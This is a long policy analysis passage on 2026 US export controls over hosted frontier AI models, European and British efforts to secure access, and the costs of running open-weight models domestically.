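The June order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with industry. According to the White House (2026), it collects reports of flaws, coordinates software scanning so that teams don't duplicate work, and helps defenders decide what to patch first. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to find flaws, according to CyberScoop.

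Within days, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also put the White House in charge of the government approval that Anthropic and OpenAI would need for their lists of partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays the claim, which came from two unnamed people. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

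The denial was narrower than the claim because it covered approval of releases, but not approval of the customers who get early access. Lutnick's annex had been a list of approved customers. The June order also provides for officials to help select trusted partners, though in a different section from the clearinghouse. CNBC's sources may have been right that the White House wanted control over the lists but wrong about which body would exercise it, since the official description of Gold Eagle does not give it that role.

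On 4 August, White House staff presented the voluntary framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the White House decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people Axios interviewed. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the government must store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of who does. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

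Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) reports that the text was still unpublished in mid-October, and that it was still unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

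As of December 2026, the US has no public licensing system for frontier models. Developers submit models voluntarily, under terms that their foreign customers can't read, and they know what Commerce can do if they refuse. Asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Companies still handle applications for access, but the government takes part in some decisions, such as Anthropic's review of each applicant for its most specialised tier of cyber access.

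### Secrecy and missing criteria

Members of Congress from both parties have questioned this way of governing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Companies that weren't invited to the August meeting have another grievance, since they can't tell whether their next model will count as covered.

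The government has a fair reason to keep some of this secret. A published test of hacking skill would show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But that reason covers only the test questions and perhaps the threshold. It doesn't explain why a bank in Toronto may not know whether foreign firms can qualify or how to apply. The Diffusion rule was public, including its list of trusted countries and its threshold. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests a middle course, in which BIS would identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control on any model that has them. Kessler told the committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily improve national security.

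The June order also weakens the claim that governments judge better because they know more. A report by researchers at a private company apparently triggered it. Kessler named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models, but according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government may have had secret intelligence about who was trying to use the model, and RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) mentions White House concern about access from China. The government has not published any such intelligence, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted on better information or out of alarm.

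### Whether hosted access is an export

Export control law was written for goods and technical information that cross a border. With hosted access, only the user's request and the model's answer cross it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that this advice is still on the BIS website. Congress has also been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

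The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in every country.

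For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases either one. Commerce could respond that rivals can use distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations expressly exclude that version from deemed exports. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should count for a model if it doesn't count for ordinary software.

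Another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if somebody needed it to develop a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such item.

These doubts matter less for weights, which probably do count as technology. Washington therefore has a much clearer right to refuse a foreign government a dedicated copy of an American model in that government's country than to refuse it a subscription. In November BIS issued a new rule on remote access, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes it as covering advanced chips and servers and does not mention models.

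Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to strike down the order and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so it may be able to argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Anthropic had the most at stake and chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find cooperation faster than litigation. Cooperating is probably sensible for each company, but if they all do it, the courts may never rule on how far Commerce's power extends.

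### Allies and trust

The Diffusion rule favoured close allies, but the June letter applied equally to a Canadian bank and a Russian one. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and public bodies in allied countries had no warning of the cut-off and no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that a producing state can withdraw access in days, "without regard to alliances".

American officials can answer that the interruption lasted less than three weeks, that US users lost the models too, and that Fable 5 came back everywhere on the same day. However, the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were American. For a company using Fable 5 to write software, the interruption was an expensive nuisance. It would be far more serious for a national cybersecurity agency that had built its defences around Mythos 5, particularly if an attack came during those weeks.

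The episode also gave other states a reason to look for non-American models, which matters for American security as well as sales. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called this "concerning" and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if the US slowed itself down. Supporters of state control can reply that the release of an open model that is weaker at hacking doesn't justify giving out a stronger one. But a customer who switches to Kimi K3 is no longer subject to American controls or to monitoring by an American host.

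### China's draft controls

Switching to a Chinese model exposes the customer to a different government. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

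The American order in Lutnick's letter stopped foreigners from using a hosted service, whereas the Chinese draft regulates the transfer of the technology itself and does not restrict hosted services. A ministry outside China that has already downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, but its access to the next version could depend on a Chinese export licence.

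## The view that other states should negotiate guaranteed access

Very few countries could build a frontier model in the next few years, and even the European Union would struggle. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates that sovereign frontier AI would need hundreds of billions of euros, which public money could only partly cover. It warns that without this investment, Europe would remain "a vulnerable user" of systems that others can suddenly switch off. Supporters of negotiation reply that governments already depend on other countries for oil and weapons, and that they make agreements to reduce the risk that those countries will refuse to sell.

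Britain has relied on American missiles for its nuclear deterrent for sixty years, an extreme example of an ally depending on American technology for something vital. In 1960 the United States agreed to supply an air-launched missile called Skybolt, but it cancelled the missile two years later. After a diplomatic crisis, the two governments signed a formal agreement in 1963 for Polaris submarine missiles. They later extended the agreement to Trident, and it is still in force. But Britain carries the missiles on its own submarines, and oil importers in the International Energy Agency keep reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A government can't stockpile hosted access to a model, so it needs to negotiate for either a dedicated copy or a credible promise of continued service.

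### ENISA and Mythos

The EU's attempt to get Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is the best-documented negotiation so far. Anthropic had left most of Europe's regulators out of the model's April launch. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states then demanded access, according to The Next Web. They had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, and no European institution could see the findings. By May the Commission was making threats as well as requests. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted by IAPP, said that once the EU's AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

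Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May. That weekend the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the offer on 1 June. It was only an offer, though some coverage treated the matter as settled. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up suitable safeguards, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access.

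Both sides still had to agree on "secure access", as a source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* put it. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, one open question was how far Anthropic could reach into EU systems when European officials used the model. This is a serious matter for any government, because an agency that uses a hosted model to look for vulnerabilities in its own network may also be revealing them to whoever hosts the model.

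The talks were still going on when the US directive of 12 June barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Accounts of what ENISA lost conflict. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes the agency in one paragraph as still negotiating and in the next as a Glasswing member that had lost its access. The summary of Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) also lists ENISA as cut off. But ENISA had told reporters in early June that it had no access, and the Commission did not announce any testing until September. ENISA therefore probably lost the prospect of access rather than existing access. Constantin reports that two of Anthropic's earliest partners, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview throughout.

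From then on, the EU had to persuade the White House as well as Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wrote on X that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). The controls ended on 30 June and European customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, but ENISA still did not have Mythos 5. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models.

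On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports the only two known conditions, which are that ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had released version 5.1 nine days before the Commission's announcement, so ENISA's model was already out of date. Anthropic declined to comment, and the Commission did not explain in its statement how the two sides had settled the question of Anthropic's reach into EU systems.

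*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra by then. Having a second supplier reduced the effect of Anthropic's delay, although both suppliers are subject to the same government.

The delay was damaging because early access quickly loses value. If Anthropic was right in June that rivals would catch up within six to twelve months, ENISA spent more than three of those months waiting. Its access also covers only a small part of what Europe needs. ENISA advises and coordinates, but it does not run the hospitals, grids and ministries of 27 countries. Those bodies still have to apply to the companies themselves or rely on what ENISA passes on.

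### The European Blueprint

In its July plan, the Commission complained that providers and foreign governments decide who gets these models, often without revealing their criteria. In response, the Commission and ENISA will write a European Blueprint for structured access to advanced AI capabilities for cybersecurity, a guidance document explaining how providers can give European organisations access safely and without undue delay. The Blueprint is due in the fourth quarter of 2026. By early December the Commission had apparently not published it, so its tiers and criteria are still unknown.

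Under the plan, the Blueprint should set criteria for each type of user, including EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and provide a way to identify those users. Users would themselves have to meet security standards. A common mechanism would speed up applications, give the EU early notice of planned access programmes and let organisations with access share what they learn.

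The Record calls the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure but notes that the plan has no legal force. Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, and under the plan the Blueprint will create no new obligations for providers. Providers still have one modest reason to follow it. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce serious risks, and the Act's code of practice lists staged access as one way to do so. A developer that follows the Blueprint might therefore cite this as evidence that it is managing those risks.

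Published criteria would have helped in April, when European agencies did not know what Anthropic wanted from them. They would have done very little in June, because Anthropic was obeying an order from its own government. The plan calls for contingency measures in case a provider or "a third-country authority" restricts or withdraws access. These would set out how the EU responds to a cut-off, presumably including moving agencies to another model, but would not prevent one.

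The European Commission also proposes to explore joint procurement, in which member states would buy access together. The 27 governments buying together would be a much more important customer for Anthropic or OpenAI than a small country's cybersecurity agency. The Commission also proposes a secure testing platform, run by ENISA and its own research centre, where operators of critical infrastructure could try out models without risk to real systems. Participants would pay their own costs and bring their own access keys, so the platform would help organisations that already have access to use it well, but not those that have been refused.

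### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain began the year in a much stronger position. AISI had built a reputation for testing models before release, which the leading developers allowed voluntarily. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

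This relationship did not protect Britain from the June directive. According to The Next Web's account of the Brussels talks, Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington.

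The explanation came later that month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and said the policy was justified "because they're American companies". Anthropic said publicly that it was working with the government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

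The American argument is partly reasonable, since a government that wants to patch its own networks first will not want anyone else to have the tool, even a close ally. But an evaluator needs time before the release, while the developer can still fix what the tests uncover. A short wait might hinder AISI little, but one that lasts beyond the release defeats much of the purpose of testing. The US also loses out, because AISI is good at finding jailbreaks like the one that alarmed Commerce in June.

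On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried Reuters' summary of the report, says that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. If the Telegraph was right, American developers can again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration, but Britain has no more protection against another such request than it had in August.

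### What an agreement would have to contain

The events of 2026 suggest five terms that a durable agreement would need. The table sets each of them against what happened without it.

| Term | What happened in 2026 | What an agreement could promise | Who would have to promise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | European agencies had no published test to meet in April | Any listed type of body that meets a set security standard qualifies | The provider, with its government's consent |
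| Notice | Allies had no warning of the June directive | A minimum warning period, except in a defined emergency | The producer state |
| Exemption for allies | The directive treated Canada like Russia | Named allied organisations keep access when new controls begin | The producer state |
| Transition time | Users lost both models at once | Existing users keep the model while they move to another | The producer state and the provider |
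| Remedies | Foreign users had no contractual remedy | Refunds, and a quick review of the decision | The provider for refunds, the state for review |

The last column matters most because no contract can oblige a company to break its own country's export law. A company can publish criteria and refund its customers, but a European ministry with a generous contract from Anthropic would still have lost Fable 5 in June. Only the US government could have granted the terms that would have helped the ministry most.

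Advance notice is a good example. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, citing Axios, reports that officials gave the company 90 minutes before the restrictions took effect. If so, Anthropic could not have given a hospital in Madrid a month's warning. American officials would object that if they had just learned of a dangerous flaw, a hostile user could exploit it during the notice period. An agreement could meet this objection by letting the US suspend access for the public immediately while keeping it for a list of known government users.

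The US has made exemptions of this kind. In 2024 it exempted most defence trade with Britain and Australia from licensing, provided that buyers and sellers were on a list of authorised users. It did so only after determining that both countries' export controls were comparable with its own. Allies who wanted the same treatment for AI models would probably face similar demands over how they store access keys, whom they employ and which foreign companies they allow to access the system. Lutnick's second letter in June also shows that Commerce can exempt a list of organisations within two weeks of imposing a control. ENISA, AISI and their counterparts could be on such a list before the next control begins.

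Remedies are harder to design, because money would not help an agency in the middle of a cyberattack. A better remedy would be a dedicated copy of the model, stored in the allied country, which the agency could start using if the hosted service stopped. This would resemble an oil reserve, except that the copy would steadily fall behind newer models. The US government would also be reluctant to agree, because the copy would contain the weights, over which it has its clearest legal control, and a thief who stole them from a badly protected ally could use them indefinitely. This remedy is therefore realistic only for a few allies with very secure facilities, and perhaps only for models that are no longer the newest.

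### What dependent states can offer or threaten

Washington has little reason to sign such an agreement unless it gets something in return. The EU's most obvious asset is its market. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate advanced models, restrict them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Regnier implied in May that these powers would also get Europe access to Mythos.

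These powers are less useful for that purpose than Regnier suggested. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to assess its risks, but it does not entitle a Spanish grid operator to use the model to find flaws in its own software. The Act applies to models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer might avoid a demand by keeping its strongest model in America. This would be difficult with Mythos 5, since Fable 5 has the same weights and is on sale in Europe, but easier with a model like Mythos Preview that has no public version. The Commission's most severe sanction, removing a model from the market, would also deprive Europeans of the model they want to use. It could still hurt a developer that sells many other products in Europe, but it is a weak threat against the US government, which cut off access in June.

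Withholding chip equipment looks like a stronger threat. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Zeiss in Germany makes some of their most important optics. No American developer could train a frontier model without chips made this way. But a ban on exporting new machines would take months or years to affect the supply of computing power, because existing factories would keep running. It would first hurt the chipmakers that buy the machines, above all TSMC in Taiwan, rather than the White House. ASML also relies on American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, so the US could retaliate quickly. And the Dutch government issues the export licences, so the other 26 EU members would need its agreement.

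The Netherlands could use this position less aggressively. It has restricted ASML's sales to China for years, largely at Washington's urging, and it could ask for guaranteed access to American models as one condition of continued cooperation. Japan, which also makes essential chip equipment, could do the same. Britain made a similar bargain in 1960, when it agreed to give American submarines a base in Scotland while the US was promising it Skybolt. When the US later cancelled Skybolt, the base gave Washington a reason to find Britain a replacement.

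States can also gain influence by making themselves useful. AISI has influence because it finds problems that developers and US officials want to know about. ENISA may gain some from its testing of Mythos 5, particularly if it reports flaws in software that Americans also use. The Commission plans to fund a European capacity for evaluating models in 2027, partly because most leading evaluators are outside the EU. Such expertise costs much less than a frontier model, and states can use it as leverage without threatening an ally. However, AISI had more of it than any other foreign body, and that did not prevent the September request. AISI's expertise may have helped to reverse the request, but nobody has published the reasons for the reversal.

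A credible alternative supplier would also strengthen a state's bargaining position. After Anthropic excluded European banks in the spring, the French bank BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with Mistral, a Parisian AI developer, according to heise. A buyer who can go elsewhere gets better terms, even if the alternative is somewhat worse. This is one reason negotiating for access and investing in domestic models are less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest.

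### GPS and Galileo

If the US signed a guarantee of access, its allies would still have to decide how far to rely on it. They faced a similar decision over GPS, which the American military built and still controls. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to make the system available to civilians around the world. The US kept that promise, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so that a receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the ability to degrade the signal in this way.

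Europe decided to build its own system, Galileo, anyway. The Commission proposed it in 1999, and governments approved it in 2002 despite American objections. Getting it into service cost roughly €10 billion, and its first services began in December 2016. In the meantime, Europeans used GPS every day and the US never withdrew it. Washington showed that it can keep such a promise for decades, but Europe did not think a promise was enough for something its armed forces and emergency services depended on. In 2004, once it was clear that Galileo would go ahead, the US and the EU signed an agreement to make the two systems work together. Having an alternative did not end the cooperation and probably improved Europe's terms.

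Access to AI models is harder to guarantee than access to GPS. GPS satellites broadcast one civilian signal to everybody, so the US cannot easily deny it to France without also disrupting American aircraft and phones there, whereas a company hosting an AI model can close a single account. A promise about GPS also keeps its value, because a receiver bought twenty years ago still works. A promise of access to Mythos 5 was worth less by the time Mythos 5.1 appeared, so a useful guarantee has to cover future models whose dangers are not yet known, which is much more to ask of a government. Galileo took 17 years and cost billions, while the Commission's estimate for frontier AI is in the hundreds of billions. Even if Europe decides to build its own models, it will need an agreement to cover the years until they are ready.

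Galileo also shows that Europeans put conditions on access. Britain had helped to pay for the system, but it lost access to the encrypted service for governments when it left the EU, and in 2020 it abandoned plans for a national replacement. An ally's access to a security system usually depends on the wider relationship, whatever the ally contributed in the past.

American policy on AI has been far less steady than on GPS. Since early 2025 Washington has scrapped its list of trusted countries, cut off all foreigners and then relented, and apparently reversed its request about British testing. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observed in July that the administration was regulating powerful AI in a way it had earlier indicated it would not. Several of these reversals favoured the allies, but they still make a private assurance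 from the current administration hard to rely on, because officials can withdraw it as quickly as they gave it. A published exemption in the export regulations would be better, because a future government could repeal it only in public, and companies and allies would probably have some time to object.

Optimists also argue that American developers need foreign customers, because they have spent enormous sums on models and data centres and cannot earn the money back from Americans alone. This gives the companies a strong reason to lobby on behalf of foreign customers, as OpenAI did when it objected to the staged release of GPT-5.6.

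This protection seems stronger for public models than for restricted ones. After the June controls ended, Fable 5, which earns money from customers worldwide, returned to Europe on 1 July, but Mythos 5, which only a few approved organisations may use, reached ENISA in September. Mythos 5's greater danger explains much of the delay, but its lower revenue may too. A ministry that uses a public model for drafting and analysis can expect the developer to press for its access. A cybersecurity agency that needs the restricted version has a greater need for a written guarantee from the US government, because it brings in little money and asks for the capability that worries Washington most.

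## The view that states should run the models they depend on

Even with a signed guarantee, a ministry using a hosted American model would still depend on a company that has to obey American orders. Supporters of the fourth position want governments to run the models themselves. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, makes the case as many European officials would in a short note, *Dependence Day?* (June 2026). The Council saw the order of 12 June as proof that the "kill switch" Europeans had been warning about was real.

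The Council doesn't expect Washington to shut down European office software or cloud hosting on a large scale or for long, but it cites narrower cases. In 2019 Adobe moved to suspend its services in Venezuela to comply with an American executive order, although it got a licence to continue within weeks. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the US imposed sanctions on him in 2025. A tax office or benefits agency that builds its casework around a foreign model exposes everybody it serves to a similar risk.

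Moving the servers does not remove that risk. In the Council's view, hosting on French soil may give France some leverage with Washington but "would not suffice" to prevent a cut-off of American services. In June, companies that used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost it when everyone else did because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the order bound Anthropic rather than the platforms. Hosting the model in France would not have kept it available as long as Anthropic controlled it.

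The Council wants Europe to do its own frontier research, using a share of public supercomputers such as Alice Recoque in France and Jupiter in Germany. It warns against only building applications on top of others' models. But a state can protect itself from a cut-off without training a model if it has a copy of the weights and enough machines to run them, an arrangement known as sovereign inference. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding the weights can keep using the model on its own terms, whatever happens to the vendor's policies or finances. Politicians often call both training and inference "sovereign AI", although training costs billions and inference can start at a few million.

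### The price of training a frontier model

Woodward and Rogoyski collect recent cost estimates, all rough and some from a consultancy. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, which they treat as the basic unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs almost $40 billion. The cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars this year and is projected to cost $1–3 billion in late 2027.

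Research staff account for another quarter to half of development costs, and few governments could hire them at any price. The European Commission's estimate of hundreds of billions of euros is far higher, presumably because it covers keeping up for many years rather than training one model.

Matching an old model keeps getting cheaper. Better methods alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A determined state could therefore keep training the equivalent of last year's best model, if it could find the people. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, considers both a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign models, but concentrates on access because a successful European project would cost so much.

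### National programmes

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the US and China. The first version, from April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), and by August the index listed 184. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* attributes nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment to the United Arab Emirates and Japan, though the investment totals mix announced plans with money already spent. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

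About 40% of the model projects train a model from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all of these models are far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. South Korea's A.X K1 is one of the larger ones, with 519 billion. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it for about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, or roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. In July the cloud company Hyperstack was charging $2 an hour for the slightly older H100. At that price, the main training run would have cost about $4–5 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

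Small models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. But translating a canton's documents is a much easier task than replacing Fable 5 for a ministry.

The largest programmes mostly build computing capacity, and each one keeps some foreign dependence.

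| Programme | Scale | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, within a €200 billion investment plan | Imported chips |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 | Imported chips; American frontier models |
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; a planned five-gigawatt campus | American chips and export conditions; limits on cooperation with China |
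| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned; a target of 2,200 megawatts | American technology and the rules attached to it |
| Mistral in France | A framework agreement with the armed forces ministry | Nvidia chips; some American shareholders |

The planned EU gigafactories would together have 400,000 to 500,000 chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in America, which makes training more expensive. The French Council adds that a new data centre in France does little for French autonomy if American companies take most of its capacity.

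A frontier training cluster needs some 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. British firms are using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. The government is paying for domestic computing, evaluation and expertise, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it has never claimed to be buying parity with the frontier.

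Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud" has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips inside the emirate and keeps government data there, but CNAS lists the American company Oracle as its operator. By the French Council's reasoning, this only partly solves the problem, because the US government could give Oracle an order as easily as it gave one to Anthropic.

Mistral comes closer to what the Council has in mind. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Mistral, a French company, trained the models, and French law governs the contract. But Mistral still buys its chips from Nvidia, and a government could run stronger models itself.

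CNAS concludes that building national data centres only shifts dependence from one layer of American technology to another. This is true, but the layer matters. A hosted model can become unavailable in 90 minutes, as Fable 5 reportedly did. If Washington blocked chip sales to France, the chips already in French data centres would keep working for years, giving France time to find others or negotiate.

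### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running them takes much more expensive equipment, because the chips must hold the whole model in fast memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), vLLM's guide to running the model with its widely used software, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia B300 chips or sixteen B200s. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the guide to a similar program, lists 32 of the older H100 chips. It also covers AMD and Huawei chips, so a state can avoid Nvidia, although AMD is American and Huawei is Chinese.

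Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Based on the cluster figures above, each chip would cost $30,000–50,000, including its share of the surrounding equipment, and draw 1.3–1.8 kilowatts. A 64-chip installation would cost about $1.9–3.2 million and draw 83–115 kilowatts. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip. A government would also want a second site in case the first failed, which would bring the total to $4–6 million before staff and buildings.

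The number of people this would serve depends heavily on how well the operators set it up. Lambda, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on sixteen B200s, handling 32 requests at a time. Each request had 8,192 tokens of input, roughly a long report, and 2,048 tokens of output. Each user got about nine tokens per second, so a full answer took more than three and a half minutes. Four such groups of sixteen chips would complete about 2,100 requests an hour. A user who posted results on Moonshot AI's download page ran the model on sixteen H200s and got about half Lambda's total output.

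vLLM reports over 2,000 tokens per second per chip on Nvidia's newer GB300 systems when it tunes for total output rather than speed for each user. It does not specify whether this includes the tokens that the model reads as well as those it writes. The table applies both readings to 64 chips. It uses requests the size of Lambda's, and assumes that each official sends five of them in the busiest hour of the day.

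| Performance assumed | Requests per hour | Officials served |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda's test, multiplied by four | 2,100 | 420 |
| vLLM's best rate, input and output | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| vLLM's best rate, output only | 225,000 | 45,000 |

A competent team would probably beat Lambda's result but fall well short of vLLM's best, so a reasonable guess is that one installation could serve a few thousand officials. Software agents would reduce that number sharply, because an agent that writes code all day takes up a place continuously, and at Lambda's settings 64 chips provide only 128 places.

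Based on the first two rows, 100,000 officials would need between about 700 chips, at $21–36 million, and about 15,000, at $460–760 million. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic inference for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is within that range. Even $760 million is well below the price of one frontier training cluster.

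A government doesn't necessarily save money by running the model on its own hardware. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its hosted version of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At that price, the 2,100 requests in the table's first row would cost about $77. The hardware alone costs $55–91 an hour when spread over four years of continuous use, and it would often sit idle at night, when government offices are mostly empty. A well-tuned, busy installation would be far cheaper than the hosted service, but a lightly used one would cost more, and the government would be paying the difference for privacy and protection from a cut-off.

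Small states can manage the technical work of running a model. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, published by the operators of Bulgaria's Discoverer+ cluster, gives detailed instructions for running an earlier Moonshot model on a single server with eight chips.

### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates these gaps by finding the first day that a public closed model matched the open model's score on a broad index. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December, scored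 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 prompted the French Council's note. Less than six months later, a European ministry could download Ergo, an American model with a similar overall score, and run it where no export order could shut it off. This is a strong example for supporters of sovereign inference, although one index score doesn't show that Ergo would do every job as well as Fable 5.

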